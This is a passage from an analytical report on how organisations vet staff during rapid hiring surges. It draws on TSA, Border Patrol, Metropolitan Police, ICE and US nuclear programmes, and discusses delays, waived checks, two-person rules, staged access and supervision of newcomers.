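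Czyz also reported that in early 2025, agencies took an average of 206 days to complete the fastest 90% of initial Top Secret clearances, against a goal of 114. The figure for high-risk posts, which include those with Top Secret access, rose to 220 days that summer, then fell to 148 in January to March 2026. Most of the recent improvement came from faster investigations. The table gives the Performance Accountability Council's averages for DCSA investigations alone, in days.

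| Initial investigations | Jul–Sep 2025 | Oct–Dec 2025 | Jan–Mar 2026 | Apr–Jun 2026 | Goal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High risk, fastest 90% | 157 | 108 | 90 | 67 | 80 |
| High risk, all cases | – | – | 108 | 82 | 45 |
| Moderate risk, fastest 90% | 68 | 59 | 51 | 49 | 40 |
| Moderate risk, all cases | – | – | 61 | 57 | 15 |

Moderate-risk posts include those with Secret access. DCSA has met the old goal for high-risk investigations, which excluded the slowest tenth of cases, but it is far from meeting the new goals, which include all cases. Intelligence agencies tell applicants to expect the clearance process to take nine to twelve months on average, according to the U.S. Intelligence Community's *Security Clearance Process*. Some of these agencies add a polygraph or a psychological evaluation.

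These figures should be treated with some caution. The Performance Accountability Council's report for January to March 2026 gave 57 days for the fastest 90% of Top Secret investigations and called the results the fastest in over a decade. Its next report gave 90 days for the same quarter. The first number may have covered only the end of the quarter, but anyone who relied on it for the whole quarter would have underestimated the time by more than a third.

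GAO's *Personnel Security Clearances* (2025) had already found a larger problem with the earlier data. Of the 42 official statistics on processing times that it checked, 36 (86%) were inaccurate. Most of the errors arose because DCSA removed the slowest 10% of cases separately for each phase before averaging, instead of removing the slowest 10% overall, which made the delays in every phase look shorter. For example, the official average for starting a case at the General Services Administration was 28 days, but the correct figure was 36. The method affected 95% of the clearances completed across the government and understated times from 2020 to 2024. DCSA says it has corrected the method for data from fiscal year 2025 onwards.

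The queue has also started to grow again. DCSA's inventory dropped from 259,000 cases in the summer of 2024 to about 100,000 in early 2026. By the quarter that ended in June, it had risen to 121,000 according to the council's main report, or more than 152,000 according to its supplement. One reason is that investigators have to follow up some of the alerts that continuous vetting produces, and these cases rose from 9,000 to 27,000 in one quarter. Military and seasonal recruitment added more cases. Any new group of applicants, such as the AI lab staff whom some proposals would clear, would compete for the same investigators.

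### Whether speed has to cost quality

Some delay serves no purpose and can be removed without weakening the checks. When an agency submits a form with missing fingerprints or the wrong level of investigation, fixing the mistake takes an average of 12.5 days. Agencies cut the share of rejected cases from 3.9% in late 2025 to 2.9% by June 2026, but averaged over all cases, this saved only about an eighth of a day each.

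Agencies can save more time by accepting another agency's decision to clear an employee instead of repeating the investigation. Within the Pentagon, this now takes about two days. The second agency inherits any mistake in the original investigation, but the same check would probably have missed it again.

Automation can speed up adjudication. In 2026 DCSA extended an automated system to more types of moderate-risk case, so that fixed rules can approve files with no issues or only minor ones. The Performance Accountability Council reports that people whose cases qualify start work more than 20 days sooner, and that adjudicators can spend the time saved on harder cases. The investigation is unchanged, but nobody reads the files that appear clean. That is acceptable if the rules send every doubtful file to a human. USIS allegedly took the same risk with its easy files in secret, whereas here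 the government has chosen the rules and can test them.

DCSA is also trying out artificial intelligence. *AI is taking background checks from 'months to hours,' clearance agency says* (DiMolfetta, 2026) quotes an official who says the agency wants AI to make "little tiny decisions" and pass the results up to a human. Whether this preserves quality depends on how often the human notices a wrong result, particularly late in the day with a long queue.

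Other reforms save time by changing the check. Agencies requested 7,716 periodic reinvestigations in January to March 2025 and 73 in April to June 2026. The old reinvestigations could include interviews with the employee and people who knew them, while continuous vetting relies mainly on automated searches of records. This saves investigators time and should reveal a new arrest sooner, but they may not hear about a colleague's worries if those worries never lead to a record. Taking references by telephone is a smaller change, since investigators ask the same questions without having to travel, though they may learn less than they would in person.

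The American experience therefore does not show that faster vetting must be worse. Much of the time goes on waiting, correcting forms and repeating work, and an agency can reduce all three without asking fewer questions. But the government has much better evidence on speed than on quality. It planned to have measures of investigation quality by fiscal year 2010, but Farrell found in 2018 that it still had none and had set no new date. The council's quarterly reports for 2026 give figures for days, cases and enrolments but not for how often an investigation misses something important. In its current plan, DCSA promises to make its faster times permanent and "prove the quality behind them".

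An organisation could test whether a reform has made its checks worse by having a second team reinvestigate a random sample of finished cases without seeing the first result. If the second team finds serious problems no more often after the reform than before it, the checks have probably not got worse. The sample would have to be large, since serious problems are rare, and the second team would take investigators away from the queue. The organisation will be reluctant to spare them during a hiring surge, so it should set up the comparison before the surge begins.

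## Standards lowered or waived in hiring surges

An employer that cannot vet people faster can still fill its posts by lowering or waiving its standards. Critics call this "lowering the bar", a phrase that covers four acts with different risks. Suppose a police force sets a pass mark of 60 in its entrance exam, refuses anyone convicted of a crime in the past ten years, telephones two referees, and waits for a criminal-records check before a recruit starts work. The government then tells it to double its intake.

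The force can keep every rule but still accept weaker candidates. If the weakest successful applicant scored 75 last year and 60 this year, the standard has dropped even though the pass mark is the same. The force can also change a rule, for example by ignoring convictions more than five years old. It can waive a check for some recruits, perhaps by telling staff not to ring the referees of anyone who has served in another force. Or it can defer a check, so that recruits start in January and the results of their criminal-records checks arrive in March.

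Training and supervision can partly make up for weaker recruits. When a force changes a rule for everyone, outsiders can argue about the change and the force can later count the people admitted because of it. A waived check is harder to put right, because the force does not know which recruits would have failed and may not have a list of those who skipped it.

Deferring a check ought to be safer than waiving it. If ten recruits in a thousand would fail the criminal-records check and the force defers it for 60 days, those ten spend a combined 600 days in uniform. If the force waives the check, they spend 3,650 days in uniform in the first year. But deferral is safer only if somebody finishes the check and the force can dismiss anyone who fails.

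### Airport screeners in 2002

In November 2001 Congress created the Transportation Security Administration (TSA) and gave it a year to replace private companies' passenger screeners with federal employees, and until the end of 2002 to do the same for baggage screeners. TSA met both deadlines. It considered about 1.7 million applications and hired about 55,600 people, as many as 5,000 in a week.

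TSA planned to raise the standard for screeners from a fingerprint check alone to four checks, according to the DHS Office of Inspector General's *A Review of Background Checks for Federal Passenger and Baggage Screeners* (2004). The table shows how many of these checks were unfinished for the 53,505 screeners TSA employed at the end of May 2003. A check counts as unfinished if nobody had yet ruled on the result.

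| Check | Expected time | When TSA planned to finish it | Unfinished, 31 May 2003 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fingerprints against FBI records | 2–3 days | Before training | 1,015 |
| Private check of local crime records, credit and terrorist watchlists | 7–10 days | Before training | 1,570 |
| Telephone calls to employers, schools and referees | 10–21 days | After starting work | 41,076 |
| Government records and written enquiries | 45–70 days or longer | After starting work | 35,480 |

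TSA had meant to defer only the two slower checks. Once an official approved a recruit's fingerprints, the Department of Transportation would print the identity badge the recruit needed to begin training and send it to the airport overnight. But the badge office could print only 200 a day, and TSA was soon hiring about 1,000 people each working day. TSA told the airports to issue badges themselves, so getting a badge no longer depended on fingerprint approval.

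The inspectors found 193 files that recorded both when a screener started work and when an official ruled on the screener's fingerprints. In 131 of them, about two-thirds, the screener had started first. That proportion may not hold for the whole workforce, because TSA's records were too disorganised for a statistical sample and the inspectors had to choose files by judgement. TSA had too few people to apply the requirement, though it had never decided to drop it. In July 2002 its personnel security office consisted of a supervisor, four adjudicators and a new director.

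The slowest check failed worst. In February 2003, TSA staff collected more than 500 boxes from the contractor that had run the recruitment and found forms for more than 20,000 screeners that the contractor had never sent to the investigators. TSA had believed it was only deferring these checks, but for several months it had in effect waived them. By June, it had still not begun the check for 17,506 screeners, about a third of the workforce, although they had been in the job for at least 150 days. Of the checks of this kind that it had run, 56% were on people who were not on the payroll.

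The Los Angeles Times' *Unchecked Screeners Hired by TSA* reports that, according to the inspector general, more than 18,000 people had worked for at least five months without fingerprint or other checks, and TSA had later fired 85 convicted felons. Most of the 18,000 must have been missing a slower check than the fingerprint check, which was unfinished for only 1,015 screeners. The 85 felons were a small share of those hired, about 1 in 650, but the fingerprint check was meant to keep such people out and usually took a day.

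Screeners who failed their checks were not always removed from the job. At one airport, 12 of 13 kept active badges for 89 to 255 days after TSA had disqualified them based on their fingerprints. TSA also dismissed people who had done nothing wrong. Between about March and July 2003, 309 dismissed screeners challenged the decision, and TSA reinstated 129 of them (42%), some because it had mistaken them for someone else. The error rate among all dismissals was probably lower, since people with a good case are more likely to challenge a dismissal.

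Airports that lost faith in TSA's checks also made mistakes. One operator fingerprinted its screeners again and concluded that 38 had disqualifying records, but only one had a clearly disqualifying conviction. For 32 of the 38, the FBI's records showed an arrest but no outcome. TSA researched those cases further and disqualified ten people. An organisation in a hurry is tempted to guess when the outcome is missing, and can wrongly reject or wrongly clear someone.

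TSA had cleared most of the backlog by October 2003. It told the inspectors that it now required a favourable decision on an applicant's criminal record before offering a job.

### The Border Patrol after 2006

The Border Patrol, part of Customs and Border Protection (CBP), guards the US border between official crossings. In May 2006 President George W. Bush promised 6,000 more agents by the end of 2008. The Border Patrol doubled in size between 2003 and 2009, according to AMU Edge, which drew on reporting by the San Diego Union-Tribune. The newspaper found that the agency had lowered its hiring standards, shortened academy training, delayed some background checks and skipped others. CBP officials later acknowledged that pressure to meet hiring goals had let in less qualified candidates and contributed to a rise in corruption. Because the agency made these changes together, nobody can say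 how much each one mattered.

GAO counted 144 current or former CBP employees arrested or indicted for corruption, such as smuggling people or drugs, between fiscal years 2005 and 2012. Courts had convicted 125 of them by October 2012. There were 2,170 arrests for other misconduct, including domestic violence and drunk driving, in the same period. Both counts cover the entire agency, including people hired long before the surge.

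Homeland Security officials testified that drug traffickers were trying to get their own people hired as well as to corrupt serving officers. GAO later reported that the officials said the extra hiring since 2006 had created more opportunities for both. Customs and Border Protection was meant to reinvestigate its existing staff every five years, but by July 2011 it was 10,000 reinvestigations behind (Guidi, 2011, *Hiring Boom Connected To Rise In Corruption At Border Agency*).

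Congress responded with the Anti-Border Corruption Act of 2010, which requires CBP to give applicants for law-enforcement jobs a polygraph before hiring them (DHS Office of Inspector General, 2017). By 2012, CBP was testing all such applicants.

By early 2017 so many applicants were failing the polygraph that US Customs and Border Protection (CBP) could not fill its posts, according to CFJC Today's *Corruption at US border agency led to lie detectors*. Union officials and some members of Congress believed that examiners were putting qualified people through long and hostile interrogations. A panel of law-enforcement experts appointed by the Homeland Security secretary to review CBP disagreed, calling the polygraph "an important integrity tool". The panel wanted CBP to test serving staff as well.

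A high failure rate could mean that many applicants were unfit, or that the test was failing honest people, as the National Research Council's work on polygraphs would lead one to expect. Applicants' admissions are better evidence than the machine's readings. According to a CNN report relayed by AMU Edge, one applicant admitted in the interview before the test to taking part in a gang rape. CBP was right to reject that person however inaccurate the polygraph may be. The complaint that the test fails honest people would be weaker if most rejections rested on admissions of that kind than if most rested on an examiner's reading of the charts.

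GAO (2012) recommended that CBP record which source of information led it to reject each applicant, such as a background investigation or an admission during a polygraph, and CBP has since done so. CBP can use these records to see how much each tool adds, but not to learn how many rejected applicants would have made good agents.

### Twenty thousand police officers

In July 2019 the British government began a programme to recruit 20,000 extra police officers in England and Wales by March 2023. The police inspectorate, HMICFRS, examined vetting during the programme, after a serving officer murdered Sarah Everard in 2021. HMICFRS's *An inspection of vetting, misconduct, and misogyny in the police service* (2022) accepts that any vetting system will let through some unsuitable applicants. But the inspectors, who had read 725 vetting files and 264 complaint and misconduct investigations, found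 that forces had let in too many people they should have rejected, according to Rowe's *Police vetting, misconduct, and misogyny report*. They made 43 recommendations, and the inspector responsible linked their urgency to the "scale and speed" of the recruitment programme, Personnel Today reported.

In a follow-up, the inspectors read 300 more vetting files from ten forces and had concerns about 13 (4.3%), from six forces, according to Professional Security Magazine's *Inspectorate on police vetting cases of concern*. One applicant had a connection with an organised crime group, and several former partners had accused another of domestic abuse. A questionable file does not prove that the applicant went on to do harm, and the inspectorate had already warned these forces. HMICFRS's *Annex to Home Secretary’s letter* concludes that forces had improved overall, though some had made too little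 progress on some recommendations.

London's Metropolitan Police had to recruit 4,557 of the new officers and risked losing funding if it missed the target, according to STV News' *Two serial rapists among police officers not properly vetted*. In January 2026 it published a review of its hiring in the ten years to April 2023. It began the review after several officers committed serious crimes and it noticed that it had refused a smaller share of applicants between 2020 and 2022. The review concluded that the force had been "under considerable pressure" to meet its targets for officer numbers and diversity, according to the London Assembly's *Met under ‘considerable pressure’ over its vetting processes* (2026).

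The Metropolitan Police mostly waived checks. *Met continues drive to raise standards following historical vetting review*, published by the force, says that about 5,100 recruits joined without a search of some records, such as those held by the Ministry of Defence or by Special Branch, the police unit that dealt with national security. Another 3,338 people already in the force had only limited checks when their vetting came up for renewal. Officers who transferred from other forces had no new vetting. For just over four years, the force did not collect some or all of the references it should have. It says every recruit still needed counter-terrorism clearance, but STV News reports that some started work before theirs came through, so their check was deferred.

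The force also accepted candidates whom its vetting officers had rejected. A panel reconsidered refusals, mostly of applicants from ethnic minorities, to reduce racial disparities in vetting. It upheld 391 refusals and overturned those of 114 people who then joined. The panel had the same information as the vetting officers but judged it more leniently.

The Metropolitan Police estimates that about 1,200 of some 27,300 applicants (4.4%) joined when it might have refused them. Of the 17,355 whose references may have been incomplete, it estimates that about 250 (1.4%) would have failed on their references. People who would have failed a check were not necessarily dangerous. The force decided that 39 people still serving needed full vetting again. Of these, 23 passed and eight went into a process that could end in dismissal. The review came years later, after some of the worst recruits had left.

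Two of the officers in the review were serial rapists. Cliff Mitchell joined in 2020 after the panel overturned his rejection, despite an earlier accusation that he had raped a child. David Carrick also appears in coverage of the recruitment drive, but his case shows that the force could vet badly without a surge. The check that missed an allegation of domestic abuse against him took place in 2017, two years before the programme began.

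The Metropolitan Police found these mistakes harder to correct than it had expected. In early 2025 the High Court ruled that the force could not dismiss officers simply by withdrawing their vetting clearance, because no law provided for this. *Don't copy MPS on skipped hearings, forces told* (Police Professional, 2026) reports that new regulations fixed the problem that May. Until then, a British police force that deferred a check had no lawful way to sack an officer merely for failing it. The Metropolitan Police later dismissed its first officer under the new rules and was considering 84 more cases.

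The force has since become stricter than national guidance. It now automatically refuses anyone with any record of domestic abuse, hate crime or sexual offending, and its refusal rate has more than doubled. In July 2026 the inspectorate still graded its vetting as "requires improvement", and a separate inspection of its recruitment was yet to come. Davis and Lithgow report in *Key findings from Fairfield Review as ‘systemic issues’ remain within Met Police* that the Fairfield Review, an outside assessment of the force's reforms, found that the force had substantially changed its vetting and misconduct systems but had not yet made them "fair and trusted".

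### Immigration and Customs Enforcement, 2025–2026

Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) arrests and deports people inside the United States. In July 2025 Congress gave it money to hire 10,000 more officers, and by January 2026 the Department of Homeland Security had announced 12,000 hires, more than doubling the force. The department openly abolished the upper age limit for applicants and shortened academy training. It also seems to have deferred some checks. NBC News reported in October 2025 that recruits had entered the academy before ICE finished vetting them, and that officials discovered only later that some had failed drug tests or had disqualifying criminal records. The department replied that most of the new officers were experienced police who had already been through an academy, and that they still had to meet its background requirements.

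NBC's report and the department's reply are weaker evidence than the audited files on airport screeners. Even if the report is right, a trainee at an academy can do less harm than a screener already working at an airport, and a late check that removes someone before graduation has mostly served its purpose. The danger is greater if recruits graduate before their results arrive, which a shorter course makes more likely. The polygraph law that followed the Border Patrol's expansion covers applicants to CBP, which is separate from ICE. ICE was still setting up its own polygraph programme when the DHS Office of Inspector General (2018) reviewed the department's use of the test.

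### What the cases prove

A critic of CBP told U-T San Diego that when an agency hires so many agents so quickly, corruption and misconduct follow "just as night follows day". A CBP spokesman replied that less than 1% of its staff had engaged in misconduct. Both could be right, because a larger intake contains more offenders even if hiring standards stay the same.

To tell whether a hiring surge brought in worse recruits, a force has to count offenders by the year they joined and track each year's recruits for the same length of time. Suppose a force hires 1,000 people a year and dismisses ten of each year's recruits for misconduct within five years. It then hires 4,000 in one year. If it dismisses 40 of them within five years, the number of dismissals has quadrupled but the recruits are no worse than before. If it dismisses 80, the rate has doubled and the surge may well be to blame. GAO's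 144 corruption cases are counted by year of arrest, so they cannot show whether recruits hired in a surge offended at a higher rate.

Scrutiny also distorts the numbers. The Metropolitan Police's work on standards led 287 officers and staff to leave in 2020 and 2021, and 947 in 2023 and 2024. Over roughly the same period, colleagues' reports of wrongdoing trebled, and the force began searching crime databases for the names of all its staff. Some of the increase in departures must come from looking harder. A cohort that joined shortly before such a campaign will seem worse than an earlier one whose offenders retired undetected.

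The London panel's record is the nearest thing to a test. Of the 114 people who joined after the panel overturned their vetting refusals, 25 (22%) were later linked to misconduct or crime, according to STV News. That figure means little without the rate for recruits who passed vetting at the first attempt. If 5% of those recruits were later linked to misconduct, the vetting officers had spotted a real difference and the panel was wrong to overrule them so often. If the rate was 18%, the panel did little worse than the ordinary process, and a group of 114 is too small to show a difference of four percentage points. No such link had been found for the other 89, whom the force would have lost without the panel.

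None of these counts compares recruits from a surge with recruits from ordinary years, although the organisations could have made that comparison. The Metropolitan Police stopped collecting some references and started again in April 2022, so it could compare misconduct among people who joined shortly before and shortly after that date. It would have to allow for other changes in the same period, including the end of the recruitment programme a year later. In August 2002, TSA's security officials proposed a study of whether the government's investigations or the private ones worked better. TSA never finished it, and when the inspector general recommended it again, the agency said it lacked the resources.

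An individual case can still show that overturning a vetting decision let in a particular offender. Mitchell would not have joined the force in 2020 if the panel had let the vetting officers' decision stand. That conclusion needs no comparison group, because the warning was in his file and the panel overrode it. But his case does not show how often this happens, or how many good officers the same leniency admitted.

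### The case for relaxing criteria

Defenders of faster hiring point out that empty posts also do harm. The Metropolitan Police was facing a rise in violent crime when it cut its checks, and the Fairfield Review found that the force still has too few staff working on domestic abuse. Leaving a victim's case uninvestigated because nobody has time for it is also a failure of policing, but one that no review of vetting will record.

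By deferring its criminal-records check for 60 days, the imaginary police force gets 1,000 recruits two months early. It gains 60,000 days of service but accepts 600 days served by people it will later dismiss. That may be a good trade-off if recruits spend those months beside an experienced officer. It would be a terrible one for a job in which a single bad day could lead to many deaths, or in which somebody could copy a lab's model weights in an afternoon.

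The argument also depends on what would happen if the employer waited. In 2002 the alternative to a partly vetted federal screener was often a private screener already doing the job, and private companies had to review a new screener's fingerprint record before that person screened anyone. Congress could have postponed the deadline without closing any checkpoints. The defenders have a better case when the alternative is an empty post, as it was for CBP in 2017.

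They also argue that some criteria turn away good recruits without making anyone safer. TSA could disqualify a screener for more than $5,000 of bad debt. Debt is a warning sign in people with secrets to sell, but baggage screeners have few, and many people fall behind on bills after an illness or a divorce. An upper age limit like the one ICE dropped excludes fit and experienced applicants along with unfit ones, and an employer can test fitness directly. The London panel existed because applicants from ethnic minorities failed vetting at a higher rate. If police are quicker to stop and record people from some communities, a vetting officer who relies on police records will refuse more applicants from those communities, including some no more likely to offend than anyone else.

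This is a good reason to examine each criterion, but it does not justify what most of these organisations did. An employer can tell that a criterion predicts nothing only if it knows who met it and how they turned out. The London force stopped asking for references without having concluded that they were useless, and so lost the information that might have shown whether they were. The panel's purpose was reasonable, but an accusation of child rape is more obviously relevant to police work than a debt is to searching luggage. The force's present rule of automatic refusal carries the opposite risk, because it makes no exception for an old or doubtful allegation.

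Keeping the standard can also take fewer resources than it seems to during a surge. One TSA manager estimated that in August 2002 the personnel security office had ten staff and needed 50. Forty more people would have been less than 0.1% of the workforce TSA was hiring, and managers were already telling TSA's leaders that month that the office was too small.

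## Limits on access, supervision and checks after hiring

An organisation that has hired the wrong person can still limit the damage they do. It can give dangerous access to fewer people, require two people for the most dangerous acts, widen recruits' access in stages, and keep checking staff for as long as they work there. All of these measures take up the time of experienced staff, who are in short supply at a fast-growing organisation.

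### Fewer people with dangerous access

Graduated vetting means checking people more thoroughly when their access would let them do more harm. It works best with least privilege, the rule that people get only the access their task needs. In the earlier example of 5,000 recruits, the strict test had a 63% chance of missing at least one serious risk. If only 200 of the 5,000 hold posts from which one person could cause a disaster, the chance that at least one of them is a serious risk whom the test misses is about 4%. Testing only those 200 would also wrongly flag about ten people instead of 250, so investigators could look into each case properly.

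The US Energy Department, which makes and stores nuclear weapons, tries to restrict access before it subjects more people to its deepest vetting. Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *Human Reliability Program*, managers must analyse a post's risks before adding it to the department's strictest vetting programme. If tighter physical or administrative controls would make the extra vetting unnecessary, managers must introduce those controls where practicable.

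Least privilege slows work, because an engineer who needs a restricted file at midnight has to wait or wake somebody up. In a growing organisation, new systems also appear before anyone has rated their dangers, and people who change jobs keep their old permissions. Nuclear power plants deal with outdated permissions by making them expire. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Personnel access authorization requirements for nuclear power plants* requires each plant to list the people who may enter each vital area unescorted, and to include only those with a continuing need. The manager who directs their work must approve the list again at least every 31 days. A manager who can check the list carefully with eight staff will be tempted to sign it without reading once they have forty.

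### Two people for one act

A two-person rule requires two authorised people to take part in a dangerous act, such as opening a vault or copying a protected file. If each person has an independent 1 in 5,000 chance of being an undetected risk, the chance that both are is 1 in 25 million. The second person may also catch an honest mistake.

A two-person rule can be technically satisfied without making anyone safer if the second person, such as a frightened junior colleague, does whatever the first one asks. A federal regulation on nuclear material, reproduced by FindLaw, requires companies to identify every job in which someone could steal material or commit sabotage alone, with the help of a person who lacks the relevant clearance, or by "directing or coercing" somebody else.

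The two-person rule takes two people's time for one person's work, and it becomes less useful as an organisation grows fast because more pairs consist of two newcomers. If a tenth of the staff are newcomers and pairs are random, 1 pair in 100 consists of two newcomers. If half are newcomers, 1 pair in 4 does. Managers can instead pair each newcomer with a veteran only while there are enough veterans. With 100 veterans and 200 newcomers, at least 50 of the 150 pairs will have no veteran.

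### Wider access in stages

Under staged access, recruits start with work in which a mistake or a betrayal would do little harm, and they get more access as their checks finish and supervisors get to know them. Interim access can instead put a recruit straight into the full job. Staging limits the damage a recruit can do in the months when the organisation knows least about them, but it does little against a patient spy such as Ana Montes.

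Recruits often need an escort until they get full access. *Modernizing Security Requirements* (2026), a proposal from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which regulates American nuclear power plants, would let companies building reactors escort construction workers instead of putting them through a drug and alcohol programme. The escort would have to belong to such a programme and watch the worker directly. This makes sense for someone on site for a week, but it is expensive for a large workforce, because 600 workers would need 200 escorts if each escort could watch three.

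A company that doubles its staff in a year and bars recruits from sensitive work for their first twelve months must do all of that work with its original staff, minus anyone who leaves. Those people are also training the recruits. Managers will soon want to cut the restriction to six months, and they should decide beforehand what evidence would justify doing so.

### Checks that continue

Continuous vetting can reveal arrests or debts that arise after a person is hired. The FBI's Rap Back service, for example, alerts an employer when somebody who has passed a fingerprint check has new criminal activity on record. The commission has proposed letting power plants that use such a service repeat their own criminal checks less often. Automated checks are cheap, but the number of alerts grows with the total workforce rather than with the number of new recruits, so the follow-up work continues after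 a hiring surge ends.

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission has also proposed to stop requiring plants to repeat credit checks on existing staff. It argues from operating experience that repeat checks "add little value", and that criminal records and observation at work reveal problems better. That may be true of sabotage at a power plant, but it is less convincing for people with secrets to sell, such as Thomas Cavanagh, the indebted Northrop engineer. AI labs should worry more than power plants do about employees like Cavanagh, because a thief can sell a copy of the model weights.

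### The nuclear programmes

The Energy Department's Human Reliability Program and the commission's access rules for power plants combine most of these measures. The table compares the two as they stood in July 2026.

| | Human Reliability Program | Nuclear power plants |
|---|---|---|
| Who is covered | People who work with, guard or transport nuclear explosives or the most sensitive quantities of nuclear material, or who know the weak points in protecting them on the road; other posts by special approval | Anyone who enters protected areas unescorted or could affect the plant's safety by computer; security staff; the officials who decide on access |
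| Before starting | A "Q" security clearance, medical examination, psychological test and interview, drug and alcohol tests, reviews by supervisor and management | Identity, criminal record, credit history, references, up to three years of employment history, psychological test |
| While employed | Medical, supervisory, management and security reviews every year; random drug and alcohol tests at least yearly; a psychological test every third year | Supervisory review every year; criminal and credit checks every five years, or every three for critical jobs |
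| If a recheck is late | Where only the security review is late, an official may renew the certification or remove the person temporarily | The plant must withdraw unescorted access |

The difference in the last row would matter during a backlog. A power plant that falls behind on rechecks can't use the staff who are overdue, so its managers have a strong reason to hire enough checkers. A weapons site can keep people working while their security reviews wait, which is more convenient but makes the backlog easier to ignore.

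Neither programme relies on a clearance alone. An official can refuse someone a place in the Human Reliability Program over a concern that the clearance process resolved in that person's favour. Supervisors must watch for signs such as deceit, repeated financial irresponsibility, unusual stress and marked changes in behaviour. Anyone who takes five consecutive days of sick leave must see a programme doctor or psychologist before returning to normal duties. Staff must report worrying behaviour in certified colleagues and in themselves.

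Power plants use a similar system, called behavioural observation. People must pass an exam on recognising behaviour that could put the plant or the public at risk before they can enter unescorted, and they take refresher training or another exam about once a year. Reports of such behaviour go to a reviewing official, who must suspend or end the person's access if there is reason to doubt their reliability. Staff must also report their own arrests, and the official has to reconsider their access on the day the report arrives.

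In the Human Reliability Program, a supervisor who reasonably believes somebody is unreliable must immediately take them off sensitive duties, bar them from the areas where the material is held, even under escort, and tell the programme's management within 24 hours. The removal is a precaution and does not in itself justify cutting the person's pay. Management then investigates and can reinstate the person, require treatment or some other step, or recommend that the site's senior federal manager revoke the certification. Someone who loses certification has 20 working days to ask for a reconsideration or a hearing before an administrative judge. At the hearing, the employee must show that the decision was clearly wrong or that circumstances are extraordinary, and any remaining doubt counts against them.

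These programmes place heavy demands on staff. Employees in the Human Reliability Program have to report any physical or mental condition that needs medication or treatment. Some may avoid seeing a doctor about depression because they fear being removed, in which case the programme would make them less reliable.

### Whether the nuclear programmes work

Evidence that these programmes prevent sabotage or theft is hard to obtain, because such acts are rare. If 50 sites each suffered one serious insider attack every 1,000 years on average, the chance of ten years without an attack at any of them would be about 61%. A reliability programme that halved the risk would raise that chance to 78%. Ten years without an attack would therefore be weak evidence that the programme worked.

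The evidence on drug use is better. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission reviewed about 35 years of test results from the industry and found that contractors tested positive two to three times as often as the plants' own employees. The difference may come from who takes contract work, or from how well supervisors know the workers in each group. Either way, it is a warning to organisations that use contractors to grow quickly. About 25 to 30% of drug-testing violations each year are attempts to cheat the test, usually by submitting urine that is not the donor's own. The tests catch some people willing to deceive their employer, but the figures do not show how many cheat successfully or whether those caught would have harmed a plant.

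The commission used the same results to propose cutting the annual rate of random tests from 50% to 25% for most plant employees, while keeping the higher rate for reactor operators, guards and others in critical jobs. Most of the organisations that lowered their standards in hiring surges had no comparable way of using evidence to set different levels of vetting for different jobs.

Other changes are less well supported. After the attacks of September 2001, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission ordered tighter control of who could enter power plants, according to its *Access Authorization*. It is now loosening some controls. Its 2026 proposal would drop the annual supervisory review for employees whose supervisors see them often enough to form a reasonable opinion of them. According to the American Nuclear Society's *NRC approves overhaul of FOF inspections, baseline security programs* (2026),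 the commission is also retiring its separate inspection procedures for access authorisation and fitness for duty. Annual hours of baseline security inspection would fall from 287 to between 149 and 170. Daily contact may well be better than an annual form, but someone has to check that the contact is happening, and inspectors will have less time to do so.

The Department of Energy's *Zero Based Regulating* (2026), a rule issued in May, set the Human Reliability Program's regulations to expire in July 2031 unless the department extends them. The department said it would withdraw the rule if it received significant objections. It gave these regulations five years, rather than the one year it gave many others, because the programme helps protect its staff, facilities and materials.

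### When half the staff are new

All of this observation assumes that supervisors know their staff. If nobody leaves, a workforce that doubles in a year has half its members with under a year's service, and one that triples has two-thirds. Departures raise the share. The formula is:

1 − (1 − d) ÷ g

Here g is the workforce's size at the end of the year divided by its size at the start, and d is the share of the original staff who leave. If the workforce doubles while 15% of the original staff leave, newcomers make up 57.5% of it at the end of the year. The formula assumes that no newcomer leaves within the year.

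A supervisor who has known someone for years may notice that they have become secretive or started to work odd hours, but one who met them recently has nothing to compare their behaviour with, and may be new too. An organisation can also lose experience without growing, when senior staff leave. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission has been losing staff, and FedScoop's *NRC finalizes rule allowing commercial reactor license applicants to reuse DOE, DOD* reports that one of its commissioners, Bradley Crowell, told a congressional hearing in May that the most senior people had gone and would be "replaced by interns and fellows".

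The economist Edith Penrose explained in *The Theory of the Growth of the Firm* (1959) why a company cannot end this shortage just by hiring. Managers need to know the firm and one another, and they can learn this only by working there. Existing managers have to bring in the new ones, which takes time away from running the company and planning its expansion. The number of experienced managers therefore limits how fast a firm can grow, but not how large it can eventually become, because this year's recruits can teach next year's.

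A rough calculation based on her argument shows how fast an organisation can grow while still teaching newcomers to spot risk. If every experienced employee can teach one newcomer at a time and the teaching takes a year, the organisation can double each year. If the teaching takes two years, the limit is about 41% a year. If it takes one year but only one in five experienced employees has time to teach, the limit is 20% a year.

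When it hired airport screeners in 2002, the Transportation Security Administration went from almost no staff to more than 50,000 in about a year, and it lost track of who had been checked. This fits Penrose's limit, which concerns how many people an organisation can absorb well rather than how many it can hire. The support is imperfect, because the agency's understaffed personnel security office may have lacked money rather than people who knew the agency.

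At nuclear plants, some of the knowledge can spread faster than Penrose's argument implies. Plants can teach behavioural observation by video or computer, and thousands of people can sit the same exam. Plants may also rely on one another's vetting records and accept authorisations from other plants that follow the same rules, so a worker who moves does not have to start again. An industry with common standards can therefore hire people who already know much of what they need, although they will not know their new colleagues and cannot get to know them from a training video.

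### Warnings that colleagues kept to themselves

Experienced colleagues are no help if they don't report what they notice. Jack Teixeira, a junior computer specialist in the Massachusetts Air National Guard, held a Top Secret clearance and helped maintain a classified network. He shared classified documents with online chat groups until his arrest in April 2023. He pleaded guilty and received a 15-year prison sentence.

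The US Air Force's inspector general reported in December 2023 that people in Teixeira's unit had seen him looking at intelligence he did not need for his work, and once taking notes. Supervisors told him to stop, but he kept his access. Several members knew about the incidents but did not give security officials the full details, partly because they feared the officials would overreact. The inspector general concluded that if any of them had given the full details, officials would probably have restricted Teixeira's access and ended the leaks several months earlier.

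The unit had also neglected other safeguards. Staff on the night shift could be alone for hours, and nobody controlled what they printed. Some people treated access to the network as permission to read anything on it, contrary to the principle of least privilege. A second person in the room or a limit on printing might have stopped him even if his colleagues had said nothing. The Air Force disciplined 15 people.

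The inspector general did not blame rapid hiring, but the case is still relevant to growth because it shows that having enough supervisors is not sufficient. If five colleagues notice something and each independently has a one in five chance of reporting it, the security office has a 67% chance of hearing about it. If all five fear the same overreaction, the chance may be close to zero. Newcomers may also keep quiet because they do not know what is normal or whom to tell.

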